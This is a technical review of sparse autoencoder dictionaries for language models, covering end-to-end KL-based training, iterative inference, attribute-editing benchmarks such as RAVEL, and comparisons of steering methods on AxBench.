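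BeFOND starts with a guess about which latents are on and corrects it over several steps, instead of using an encoder. Suppose the directions for French cities and the French language overlap, and an activation contains only the first. An ordinary encoder reads each latent from the activation in a single step, so it may turn both on because the activation partly matches the second. In BeFOND, once the first latent accounts for the shared part, the evidence for the second falls. Vafaii and colleagues prove that when two directions overlap without being parallel, no single-step encoder of the usual kind can compute the correct probabilities for every input. More inference steps generally improved BeFOND's RAVEL score, even though the dictionary's directions stayed the same.

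BeFOND also trains the decoder with natural-gradient updates. Under ordinary gradient descent, a latent that fires on one token in a thousand gets on average a thousandth of the learning signal of one that always fires. BeFOND's updates largely compensate for this by accounting for how often each latent is active.

The loss alone is unlikely to explain the gain. Vafaii and colleagues also tested an SAE that uses repeated inference and a similar loss, but trains its decoder with Adam, a standard optimiser. Its disentangle scores at the four widths were 0.696, 0.733, 0.734 and 0.685, below the flat BatchTopK SAE's score at each width, so changing the loss and inference procedure in this way isn't enough to produce the gain. The natural gradient isn't necessarily the cause, though, because this SAE also differs in other details from the method that uses it.

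Synthetic data with 16,384 known features gave similar results for the older SAEs. Vafaii and colleagues scored how closely the learned directions matched the true ones, with 1 for a perfect match. With standard training, the flat SAE scored 0.54 and the nested one 0.58. They then changed the training recipe to keep more latents from dying, lowered the learning rate toward the end and let more latents fire. These changes raised the scores to 0.81 and 0.84, in a single run each, improving them several times as much as nesting did. Nesting helped more with detecting when the rarest quarter of features were present. On a scale from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, the improved flat SAE scored 0.59 and the improved nested one 0.85, although the flat SAE had more active latents per input (45 against 35).

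## Dictionaries trained on the model's output

Training a dictionary on the model's predictions reduces the damage it does to those predictions, but doesn't reliably make attribute edits cleaner. In the closest comparison so far, dictionaries trained this way throughout scored worse on RAVEL, SCR, TPP and absorption than dictionaries that spent at least 95% of their training on reconstruction alone. Adding the model's output to the loss only at the end of training had mixed effects that differed between ReLU and TopK dictionaries.

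### The case for an output-based loss

RAVEL and steering tests measure how a dictionary's latents affect the model's answers, so it is natural to train the dictionary on those answers. Squared error is a poor substitute because errors of the same size can have very different consequences. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found in *Features that Make a Difference* that the effect of changing an activation by a given amount varied by up to a factor of a thousand, depending on the direction of the change.

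KL divergence accounts for these differences. For small errors it behaves like a squared error with a separate weight for each direction:

KL(ŷ, y) ≈ ½ (h − ĥ)ᵀ F (h − ĥ)

Here F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes along each direction at that token. An error of length 0.5 along a direction with weight 8 has a penalty of ½ × 8 × 0.25 = 1, while an error of length 3 along a direction with weight 0 has no penalty.

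Braun and colleagues, who introduced end-to-end training for SAEs, found that the direction along which activations vary most at layer 10 of GPT-2 small has little effect on the model's output. They replaced each activation's component along this direction with the component from another text, at every position except the first. The predictions changed by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the 30 directions with the most variance. Yet their reconstruction-trained SAE had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed away from this direction, while the end-to-end version with downstream terms had two latents in the same cluster. Training on squared error apparently led the first SAE to use hundreds of latents for variation that has little effect on the model's predictions.

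### What the first end-to-end dictionaries showed

Braun and colleagues trained dictionaries at layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small on about 410 million tokens, and ran a smaller set of experiments on a tiny model trained on children's stories. At equal L0, between 50 and 300, inserting either kind of end-to-end dictionary raised the model's prediction loss less than 45% as much as inserting the ordinary one. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but doubling the ordinary dictionary's training data or making it wider barely helped, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

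This result was to be expected because it is close to what the loss optimises. Braun and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that interpretability research should prefer explanations that account for more of a model's performance. That is a reasonable defence of using the loss to explain behaviour, but it doesn't show that the resulting latents are better for editing.

Braun and colleagues' measurements of the latents' directions are more relevant. On average, a latent's cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour was 0.166 higher in the ordinary dictionary than in the purely end-to-end one, and 0.04 higher than in the version with downstream terms. This suggests that the ordinary dictionary splits concepts more finely. For example, it had separate latents for "by" in "led by", "goes by" and "stop by", while the latents for "by" in the version with downstream terms fired across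 many contexts. Less splitting should help on SCR and TPP, where the evaluator deletes a fixed number of latents, but the paper didn't test this because it included no attribute edits or steering tests.

They also found that dictionaries trained with the purely end-to-end loss learned quite different directions when the random seed changed, while the ordinary dictionary and the version with downstream terms were much more stable. This suggests that the purely end-to-end loss might make editing harder, because many sets of directions evidently preserve the predictions about equally well and nothing in the loss favours a set that separates attributes.

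The reconstructions were also far too short. At layer 6, they averaged 31% of the original activation's length with the purely end-to-end loss, 56% with downstream terms and 92% with the ordinary loss. At layer 10, the purely end-to-end loss gave 15%. GPT-2 rescales activations before each sublayer, so a short activation with the right direction can still produce nearly the right prediction. But if latent values are about a third of their proper size and the evaluator adds the reconstruction error back, swapping a latent moves the activation only about a third as far as it should.

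### Karvonen's combined loss

Braun and colleagues suggested, but did not try, adding the reconstruction error at the dictionary's own layer. Karvonen uses a loss of this kind:

loss = ½ [‖h − ĥ‖² + α KL(ŷ, y)]

α = ‖h − ĥ‖² / (KL(ŷ, y) + 10⁻⁸)

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. In Karvonen's experiments, the squared error was 50 to 1,000 times larger than the KL term, depending on the model and layer, so it would dominate the loss without α. Recomputing α for every batch makes the two terms equal. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, α is 500 and the loss is ½ (200 + 200) = 200, the same as the squared error alone. A sparsity penalty tuned for ordinary training therefore keeps its relative weight.

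The balancing works only if training treats α as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise α times the KL divergence would simply equal the squared error, and the model's predictions would drop out of the training signal. Writing M for the squared error and D for the KL divergence, the gradient is

½ M (∇M / M + ∇D / D)

A 1% reduction in KL divergence thus counts as much as a 1% reduction in squared error, however small either has become.

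Karvonen compared full end-to-end training, which used the combined loss for all 500 million tokens, with training that used squared error for the first 475 million tokens and the combined loss for the last 25 million. The main runs used TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values of 20, 40, 80 and 160. One further configuration used Pythia-160M.

The short fine-tune closed 20–50% of the cross-entropy gap, which is the increase in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation. For example, if the replacement raised the loss from 2.50 to 2.60 before fine-tuning, it would raise it only to between 2.55 and 2.58 afterward. At L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or beat the fully end-to-end ones in about half the training time. At an L0 of 20, they did worse and had not finished converging. At 160, SAEs trained on squared error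 alone were already about as good as the fully end-to-end ones, or slightly better.

Much of the error that fine-tuning removes seems simple to correct. Karvonen found that rank-2 updates to the SAE's weight matrices, a very restricted kind of change, achieved more than half of the improvement. Small corrective layers placed after the SAE achieved about 60% of it, but added almost nothing when the SAE was already fine-tuned. A correction this simple could make the reconstruction more usable without changing which concepts the latents separate.

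### The benchmark scores

Karvonen ran SAEBench on the dictionaries trained from scratch and on ReLU and TopK SAEs from the SAEBench suite. The SAEs from the suite had already finished ordinary training and were then trained on 15 million more tokens with the combined loss. The paper plots the scores and describes their direction in words. A dash marks a result that the paper doesn't describe in words.

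| Dictionary and training | Compared with | RAVEL | Absorption | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, combined loss for all 500M tokens | The other two schedules | Lower | Worse | Lower | Lower |
| TopK, combined loss for the last 25M tokens | Squared error only | – | – | Slightly lower | Slightly lower |
| ReLU from SAEBench, 15M-token fine-tune | The same SAEs before it | Higher | – | Lower | Lower |
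| TopK from SAEBench, 15M-token fine-tune | The same SAEs before it | Lower | – | Higher | Higher |

The first row is the strongest evidence in the table because it compares dictionaries that had the same architecture and data order and affected the model's predictions to a similar degree. That similarity matters for RAVEL because SAEBench leaves out the reconstruction error, and leaving it out favours dictionaries that preserve predictions. The fully end-to-end SAEs still scored lower. The match isn't perfect, since two dictionaries that degrade predictions equally on general text can differ on questions about cities, but reconstruction quality is unlikely to explain lower scores on all four measures.

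The fine-tuning results are harder to interpret. Fine-tuning substantially raised the RAVEL scores of ReLU SAEs but noticeably lowered their SCR scores. TopK SAEs changed less, and less consistently. When Karvonen chose the best number of latents to delete for each dictionary, instead of always deleting 20, the TopK gains on SCR and TPP grew, especially at the larger width, while the ReLU SAEs still did worse than before fine-tuning. Karvonen describes no repeat runs with other random seeds, so the smaller differences could be noise. There is also no control that gave the same SAEs 15 million more tokens of ordinary training, so it is unclear how much of each change came from the new loss.

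### Correlated tokens

Karvonen suspects that the fully end-to-end SAEs scored poorly because their training batches contained related tokens. A KL loss rules out shuffling tokens across sequences, and each batch in these runs was a single sequence of 1,024 tokens. If the sequence is a football report, nearly every token pushes the dictionary toward football latents, and the next batch may push it toward latents for contract law.

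However, the SAEs trained on squared error had the same unshuffled batches, so correlated tokens could explain the gap only if they did more harm under the combined loss.

An error at one token can change the model's predictions at many later tokens in the same sequence, so the KL term links the tokens in a batch in a way that squared error does not. A single sequence might therefore provide less independent information about the KL term than about reconstruction. This is a conjecture, and the experiments don't separate this effect from other effects of the loss.

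Karvonen tested batch size in a different setting, fine-tuning wide TopK SAEs from SAEBench on 25 million tokens with either 2 or 32 sequences per batch. The scores differed only slightly. This is only modest evidence against the correlation account, because the SAEs had already learned their latents from shuffled data and 25 million tokens is a twentieth of a full end-to-end run. Fine-tuning also changes the scores of TopK SAEs only a little, so there was little loss for a larger batch to reduce. The larger batch also meant about 760 updates instead of 12,200, which could have hidden a benefit from more varied data. Karvonen suggests testing batch size in full end-to-end training as future work.

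The learning rate is another possible cause. Braun and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each type of dictionary, while Karvonen used the same one for every method and relied on the balanced loss to make the comparison fair. Balancing equalises the size of the loss but not the noise in its gradient, so full end-to-end training may have needed a different learning rate. If so, the effect appears in the benchmark scores but not in the prediction loss, which was similar across methods.

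### Shrinkage in ReLU dictionaries

Karvonen offers two reasons why fine-tuning changed ReLU SAEs more than TopK SAEs. ReLU SAEs reconstruct less accurately to begin with, so they have more room to improve. Their sparsity penalty also shrinks latent values, and a loss based on the model's predictions might correct this where the shrinkage affects those predictions.

Both reasons could explain the higher RAVEL score. Swapping shrunken latents can change the intended attribute too little, and better reconstructions would help the model keep its answers about the attributes that should stay the same. These dictionaries could therefore be better for making edits even if their latents separate attributes no better than before.

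Neither reason explains why SCR fell. That test adds the reconstruction error back, so when a latent is too weak, part of its concept remains in the activation after the latent is deleted. Restoring the latent's full strength should make the deletion more complete and raise the score. The score fell instead, so fine-tuning probably changed what the latents represent as well as how strongly they fire. Karvonen's measurements of the weights support this, because the decoder directions rotated during fine-tuning, and in most configurations they rotated more than the encoder's. A simple correction for shrinkage would only have lengthened them.

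### Preserving the answer with fewer concepts

An output-based loss can also merge attributes directly, for example in Geiger and colleagues' small network, which outputs True only when p and q are both 1.

An end-to-end dictionary can preserve all the network's answers with a single latent. The latent fires on (1,1) and decodes to the correct activation, (0.60, 1.28), which gives True. On the other three inputs, the dictionary outputs (0, 0), which correctly gives False. The average L0 is 0.25, compared with 1 for a dictionary with one latent for p and one for q, so a sparsity penalty favours the single latent. But no edit can then transfer p. With base (0,1) and source (1,0), the latent fires on neither input, so swapping its value changes nothing, whereas the correct edit would have changed the answer to True.

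A language model makes far more varied predictions, so its dictionary must keep far more distinctions. But the KL term does little to make the dictionary separate two attributes that nearly always affect the next token together. RAVEL tests for this separation when it changes a city's country but not its language.

The squared error in Karvonen's loss penalizes this merging. In the small example, the single-latent dictionary reconstructs both (0,1) and (1,0) as zero, with an error of 1 each. Separate latents would remove that error. If merging causes the low scores, training on KL divergence alone should lower them further. Karvonen fine-tuned a dictionary this way and found almost the same prediction loss with a much larger squared error, but did not report its RAVEL score.

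The low scores that Chaudhary and Geiger reported for end-to-end dictionaries on GPT-2 small fit this account, but problems with mask training made those results hard to interpret. Those dictionaries also lacked the reconstruction term in Karvonen's loss.

### Faithful but entangled

The benchmarks may also favour dictionaries that are less faithful to the model. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end SAEs could better reflect the model's internal computation, and that this computation may be more entangled than the benchmarks reward. If so, a dictionary that merged country and language would represent the model accurately.

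RAVEL's attributes can be separated more cleanly in the model than these dictionaries separate them. SAEBench's supervised reference scores 0.87, which shows that some directions can change one attribute and leave the others mostly unchanged. The model may not normally use those directions, so this doesn't refute the suggestion, but it does make a low RAVEL score a practical disadvantage for anyone who wants to edit a single attribute.

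If end-to-end latents really were closer to the model's own variables, one might expect the output to respond strongly to them. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested this on dictionaries from Braun and colleagues. They took latents that were inactive in a text, pushed the layer 6 activation along each latent's direction by up to 101 units, and measured how much the predictions changed. (Two real activations at this layer are about 82 units apart on average.)

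At an L0 of about 30, the purely end-to-end directions had the weakest effect. Directions from the version with downstream terms also had less effect than the ordinary ones for short pushes, but the difference shrank as the pushes got longer. Lee and Heimersheim think the purely end-to-end directions are spread too evenly through the activation space. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and evenly spread random directions affect GPT-2 less than random directions that follow this variation.

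Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge that matching the dictionaries on L0 may be unfair, since an end-to-end dictionary preserves more of the model's performance at a given L0. Matching on performance would pair the end-to-end dictionaries with an ordinary one at a higher L0. This would narrow the gap, because directions from dictionaries with a higher L0 had weaker effects for all three types. A direction with a weak effect per unit of length can still be useful for steering, and end-to-end SAEs do well in steering comparisons that equalise the total change in output.

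Lee and Heimersheim also moved activations toward their reconstructions and then past them. With ordinary SAEs, the model's predictions changed about as much as they did along realistic random directions. With both types of end-to-end SAE, they changed little at first and then rose steeply from about 50 units. End-to-end training seems to have produced reconstructions that are far from the original activation but still in a region where the predictions change little. In RAVEL, the evaluator swaps latents starting from such a reconstruction, so an edit might push the activation out of that region and disrupt unrelated attributes. That would lower the isolate score even if the swapped latents encoded only the target attribute. Comparing isolate scores with and without the reconstruction error added back would help test this.

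### Gradients without an output loss

Two other methods use the model's output to decide which latents matter but still train the dictionary on reconstruction. Olmo and colleagues changed the TopK rule. Their gradient SAE ranks latents by

sᵢ = zᵢ (1 + β |g · dᵢ|)

where g is again the gradient of the next-token loss, and β is 100,000. A latent with a value of 3 and a gradient of 0.00001 along its direction scores 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Another with a value of only 1 but a gradient of 0.0001 scores 1 × (1 + 10) = 11 and takes precedence. The selected latents keep their original values, and the loss is still squared error. Olmo and colleagues had found that putting the gradients into the loss itself tended to be unstable and expensive.

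At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the gradient SAE reconstructed about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and damaged the model's predictions slightly less. It also had fewer dead latents, 34% against 43% at an L0 of 32, though a fully end-to-end SAE had only 29%. Its advantage on predictions may come partly from its selection rule, which uses a gradient that depends on the actual next token. An ordinary encoder does not have that information.

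Olmo and colleagues then steered with individual latents. For each one, they identified the tokens that its decoder direction most directly promotes, added the direction to the activation, and measured the change in those tokens' probabilities. With the gradient SAE, the average increase was more than five times as large as with the TopK SAE, and other tokens gained less. The most powerful latents were about equally strong in both dictionaries, but the gradient SAE had fewer latents that did nothing.

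This result is promising for control over single words, but it is weak evidence about attribute edits. A latent for Paris's continent may act mainly through later layers, when the model reaches a question about continents, and that effect would add little to the latent's test score. The dictionaries were also trained on only about 14 million tokens, compared with 500 million in SAEBench, so short training may explain some of the ineffective latents in the TopK SAE.

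Martin-Linares and Ling's distilled core, which uses a similar product of latent value and gradient, has more direct support, because nested SAEs built around it improved on RAVEL. But their search for the core was sensitive to L0. At values between 20 and 80, few of the selected latents persisted from one training cycle to the next, and at 640 training could collapse, so they ran the distillation at 320. The latents that matter most to the model's predictions were thus hardest to identify consistently in very sparse dictionaries, including part of the L0 range where nesting helps most.

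## Steering written responses toward a concept

When researchers steer a model to write about a chosen concept, the score depends much more on which latents they use than on the type of SAE. In AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, SAEs scored far below the best supervised methods. Later studies raised SAE scores by selecting latents that affect the model's output, but part of the gain came from leaving out concepts on which SAEs did badly. All these studies used SAEs trained to reconstruct activations, so they provide almost no evidence about other training losses.

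### How AxBench scores a response

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. They sampled 500 descriptions for each of four layers in instruction-tuned Gemma models: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. The supervised methods learn each concept from 144 examples. Half are GPT-4o-mini's answers to instructions, written to include the concept, and the other half are the Gemma model's usual answers to other instructions.

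To test a method, the evaluators give the model ten everyday requests and steer it while it writes up to 128 tokens. They try 14 steering strengths for each concept, choose the best one on five of the requests and report the score on the other five. A judge model rates every response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept (C), whether it relates to the instruction (I) and whether it is fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

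score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, slightly less than the ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the score is 0.

Two responses in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) show the effect of this rule. With a latent for alcohol turned up, a model asked how to say "good evening" in French answered correctly, then warned about excessive drinking. The judge gave the response 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so its overall score was 1.5. With a latent for China turned up, a model asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, described Beijing. That response got 2 for concept but 0 for instruction, so its overall score was 0.

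Since the ratings are whole numbers, the lowest score above 0 is 1. The SAEs averaged 0.165 overall, so at least 83% of their responses scored 0. The average mostly measures how often steering works at all, and gives little information about how well it works when it does.

### Supervised methods against one kind of dictionary

| Method | Average | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 |
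|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Full finetuning | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |

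For prompting, another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the evaluators put that instruction before the request. Full finetuning updates all the model's weights. Wu and colleagues had the resources to run it for only 20 concepts at each of two sites. LoRA trains small additions to the weight matrices, while LoReFT trains a restricted edit to the activations.

ReFT-r1 learns a single direction w of unit length. During training it reads the concept's strength at each token as ReLU(h · w), and then edits every activation in the text:

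h′ = h + (average of the k largest readings) × w

The loss is the model's ordinary next-token loss, computed with the edited activations on responses that contain the concept, plus a penalty on all the other readings. The direction therefore has to both detect the concept and make the model write about it.

Among the supervised methods, the training objective strongly affects the steering score. Wu and colleagues also trained a linear probe to classify examples by whether they contain the concept. The probe, difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 each produce one direction from the same examples, and the evaluators steer with all three in the same way. The probe scored 0.098 on average, difference-in-means 0.239 and ReFT-r1 0.543. The probe told texts with the concept from texts without it as well as the other two did, so poor detection doesn't explain its low score. Training on the model's output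 doesn't always produce a high score either. A vector trained only to make responses containing the concept more likely scored 0.026, although its length, unlike the others', was not fixed, which may have made its strength hard to tune.

The table can't be used to compare dictionaries by training objective, because all the SAEs came from Gemma Scope and were trained with the same kind of loss, squared error plus a penalty on the number of active latents. They all used JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own firing threshold. AxBench therefore compares supervised methods with only one kind of reconstruction-trained dictionary, and its results don't show whether a nested or end-to-end dictionary would have done better.

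Several features of the design affect the gap between SAEs and supervised methods. The descriptions come from the SAEs' own latents, so the dictionary is guaranteed to have a latent related to each concept. But a wrong description puts only the SAE at a disadvantage, because the other methods learn from the description itself. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often focus on single words and miss broader meanings, which accounts for at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. For Gemma-2-2B, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version without instruction training.

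Difference-in-means may be at a disadvantage too. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the difference between their averages could include the two models' writing styles as well as the concept. This is an inference from the design that Wu and colleagues did not test. Difference-in-means still beat the SAEs at every site, though by only 0.018 at layer 31 of the larger model.

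The last row of the table shows that better detection doesn't necessarily bring better steering. For each concept, Wu and colleagues searched the whole dictionary for the latent that best separated the labelled examples. The detection score, which is the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

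### Latents that detect and latents that steer

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain this by distinguishing the inputs that activate a latent from the latent's effect on output. For example, a latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately has no visible effect, and turning it up strongly makes the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent at layer 22 promotes the word "hair", and turning it up by a suitable amount makes the model write fluently about a girl with messy hair.

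To find latents of the second kind, they multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the latent most directly promotes. They then amplify the latent while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and compute

output score = P(after) − P(before)

P = (1 − r/V) × p

where p and r are the probability and rank of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary. If the token ends up near the top of the ranking, r/V is almost 0 and P is roughly the token's probability. The "hair" latent scored 0.808 and the "primary" latent 0.000005. The calculation needs no labelled examples and takes about six seconds per latent.

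In a sample of 100 latents from every layer, latents in early layers mostly responded to particular input tokens, and those in late layers mostly promoted output tokens. Few latents did both, and some of those steered the model toward associated words. For example, turning up a latent for "contact" at layer 18 made the model write about "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then ran AxBench's concepts on Gemma-2-9B and removed those whose latents had low output scores.

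| SAE steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Repeated, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement they report compares their filtered scores with those published in AxBench. Compared with their own unfiltered scores, the strictest filter raised the average by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the increase over AxBench was present before any filtering.

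Changes in the scoring procedure probably explain some of that earlier increase. Arad and colleagues used a different judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and, for maths and coding concepts, drew requests from those fields. They also averaged each rating over the five test responses before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one response gets 2, 0 and 2, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Each scores 0 alone, but their averaged ratings are 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can therefore produce a positive score even when no single response combined the concept with a relevant answer.

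The filter also removes concepts from the average, which can raise the score without improving any response. For example, an SAE that scores 1 on three concepts and 0 on seven averages 0.3, but dropping five of the failures raises its average to 0.6. At layer 31, the filtered SAEs scored 0.470 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.401, but the ReFT-r1 figure is the published score for all 500 concepts. ReFT-r1 might also have scored higher on only the concepts that passed the filter.

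The filter is still useful for finding latents that will steer. In a separate test, removing latents with low output scores raised the number of promoted words in the model's text, while removing random latents did not. But the filter doesn't give someone who has already chosen a concept a better latent for it, because it only identifies concepts whose existing latent works.

Combining several latents might help more. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to steer toward it. Latents with directions similar to that of a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, which suggests that a flat dictionary may have split one useful direction among several latents.

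### Selecting latents with forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen reversed AxBench's order. They looked for latents that matched human labels well, and then used those labels as the concepts. The labels were tags that users had attached to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as those on biology, cooking and sports. For each post, they measured the share of tokens on which a latent fired, and predicted a tag whenever the share passed a threshold. They scored each match between a latent and a tag as

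F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

where TP counts correct predictions, FP false alarms and FN missed posts. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With their settings, it is about 10 for a tag on 1% of posts, so a false alarm costs ten times as much as a miss. With 60 correct predictions, 5 false alarms and 40 misses, the score is 0.57, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary F1 score. The method thus favours latents that fire on little besides the tagged topic.

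They dropped rare tags and latents with very low output scores, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and steered Gemma-2-9B with them at layers 17 and 32. The average score was about as high as the published LoRA result on several forums, but prompting still did better.

The comparison with LoRA involves different concepts and different layers. Jørgensen and Hansen copied the LoRA score from AxBench without training LoRA on the tags, and tags such as "baseball" and "dinosaur" are probably easier to write about than an AxBench description such as "programming code contains syntactic errors". They did rerun prompting, and it scored higher than the published result, possibly because the tags are simpler. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags for the same reason.

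The steering strengths are less of a problem. Wu and colleagues chose the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen believe that AxBench used one strength for all latents and present their own individual tuning as an improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen did compare 20 strengths on 15 requests at a time, against 14 strengths on five requests in AxBench, and more requests make it easier to find the best strength. But when they steered with 100 randomly chosen latents and the Neuronpedia descriptions, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's, so the change in tuning is unlikely to explain the improvement in scores.

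The test clearly favours SAEs because it included a tag only if one of the dictionaries' approximately 131,000 latents matched it well. No similar filter removed LoRA's worst concepts. The filter could also explain why selecting latents with labels worked here but not in AxBench, where Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept, even if the dictionary had no good one.

The comparison with prompting is fairer because both methods used the same tags and requests. The SAEs nearly matched prompting on the concept rating but scored lower overall, so most of the gap comes from less relevant or less fluent responses. This pattern fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of steering with latents as controlled damage to the model.

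The selection method finds better latents, not just labels that are easier to steer toward. With the Neuronpedia descriptions, the selected latents still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter. Using dictionaries with higher L0 made little difference. The method may not work on other models, because the same approach with Llama Scope SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B didn't steer well.

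### Steering scores for five types of SAE

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, ran an AxBench-style test on a much wider range of SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five types at six levels of L0, from about 50 to 820, for each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's small Qwen-2.5-3B). Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and was trained on roughly 500 million tokens. The scores below are averages over the six levels of L0, before any selection of latents.

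| Type | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.142 | 0.192 | 0.174 | 0.169 |
| BatchTopK | 0.133 | 0.194 | 0.161 | 0.163 |
| ReLU | 0.142 | 0.183 | 0.140 | 0.155 |
| JumpReLU | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.113 | 0.133 |
| Gated | 0.117 | 0.132 | 0.122 | 0.124 |

The scores are close to those of the SAEs in AxBench, so the choice of JumpReLU is unlikely to explain why SAEs did so badly there. TopK and BatchTopK did slightly better than JumpReLU on all three models, but every average is below the 0.239 that difference-in-means reached in AxBench.

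All five types reconstruct the same activation, so the table compares sparsity mechanisms and not training targets.

Even sparsity mechanisms are hard to compare here because each SAE has its own set of concepts. Wang and colleagues evaluated each SAE on descriptions of 100 of its own latents. One description refers to the word "from" in contexts of deviation or distance, and another to terms related to gravitational lensing. The judge can recognise gravitational lensing in a response much more easily than a particular use of "from". A type of SAE whose latents have more recognisable descriptions would score higher even if its directions steered no better.

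The ranking also differs from the ranking for attribute edits. In SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had the lowest scores on RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but here they tie for first on Gemma-2-2B. The discrepancy is larger on Qwen, which had the highest average steering score of the three models even though all of its SAEs had RAVEL scores between about 0.495 and 0.5, the score an edit that does nothing would get. RAVEL scores this uniform may mean that the test didn't work properly on Qwen, so they are only weak evidence that a dictionary can steer well without separating attributes.

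### A selection rule based on confidence

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token. They amplify one latent on a neutral phrase and compute

ΔC = −log p(after) − (−log p(before))

where p is the probability of the most likely token. If amplifying a latent raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is 0.22 − 1.61 = −1.39. A latent that flattens the distribution has a positive value. The rule keeps latents at one of the two extremes. Unlike the output score, it ignores which tokens become more likely, so it identifies latents that have a strong effect without checking that the effect fits their description.

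The table compares the two rules with equal numbers of latents.

| Type | Gemma-2-2B: output score | Confidence | Qwen-2.5-3B: output score | Confidence | Gemma-2-9B: output score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.310 | 0.301 | 0.271 | 0.325 | 0.187 | 0.300 |
| BatchTopK | 0.296 | 0.516 | 0.203 | 0.464 | 0.369 | 0.353 |
| ReLU | 0.206 | 0.280 | 0.317 | 0.364 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
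| JumpReLU | 0.175 | 0.238 | 0.400 | 0.448 | 0.157 | 0.258 |
| Gated | 0.177 | 0.303 | 0.268 | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.143 |
| Average | 0.233 | 0.328 | 0.292 | 0.399 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that the confidence rule improves steering by 52.52% over the output score, but this figure is the average difference in percentage points across three models. On Gemma-2-2B, for instance, the confidence rule raised the unselected score by 146% and the output score raised it by 75%, a difference of 71 points. Dividing the steering score under the confidence rule by the one under the output score gives smaller gains of 41%, 37% and 13% on the three models. The confidence rule did worse than the output score in three of the 15 combinations, most clearly for Gated SAEs on Gemma-2-9B.

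The way they chose the number of latents may have inflated the gains further. They tried groups ranging from a single latent to the top fifth, measured how well each group steered, and kept the best group for each SAE. If a tenth of all latents scored 1 and the rest 0, the average would be 0.1, but the best of several small random groups would often score 0.2 or more, so some improvement would appear even if confidence were unrelated to steering. Output-score selection also had to use the group size that worked best for the confidence rule.

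Small groups could also explain why the types now differ so much and why their ranking is inconsistent. On Gemma-2-9B, Gated SAEs have the highest score with one rule and the lowest with the other. BatchTopK has the best average with the confidence rule, and Wang and colleagues call its gains the most stable. But BatchTopK's score on Gemma-2-9B is 0.353 in one chart and 0.424 in another chart in the same paper.

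### Interpretability as a guide to steering

Choosing the SAE with the most interpretable latents would be simpler than testing how each latent affects the output. Wang and colleagues measured interpretability by having a judge model describe a latent and then use the description to predict which texts activate it. They compared the SAEs' rankings on interpretability and steering with Kendall's tau:

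τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked oppositely) / all pairs

The version of τ that ignores ties was 0.30 over all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs.

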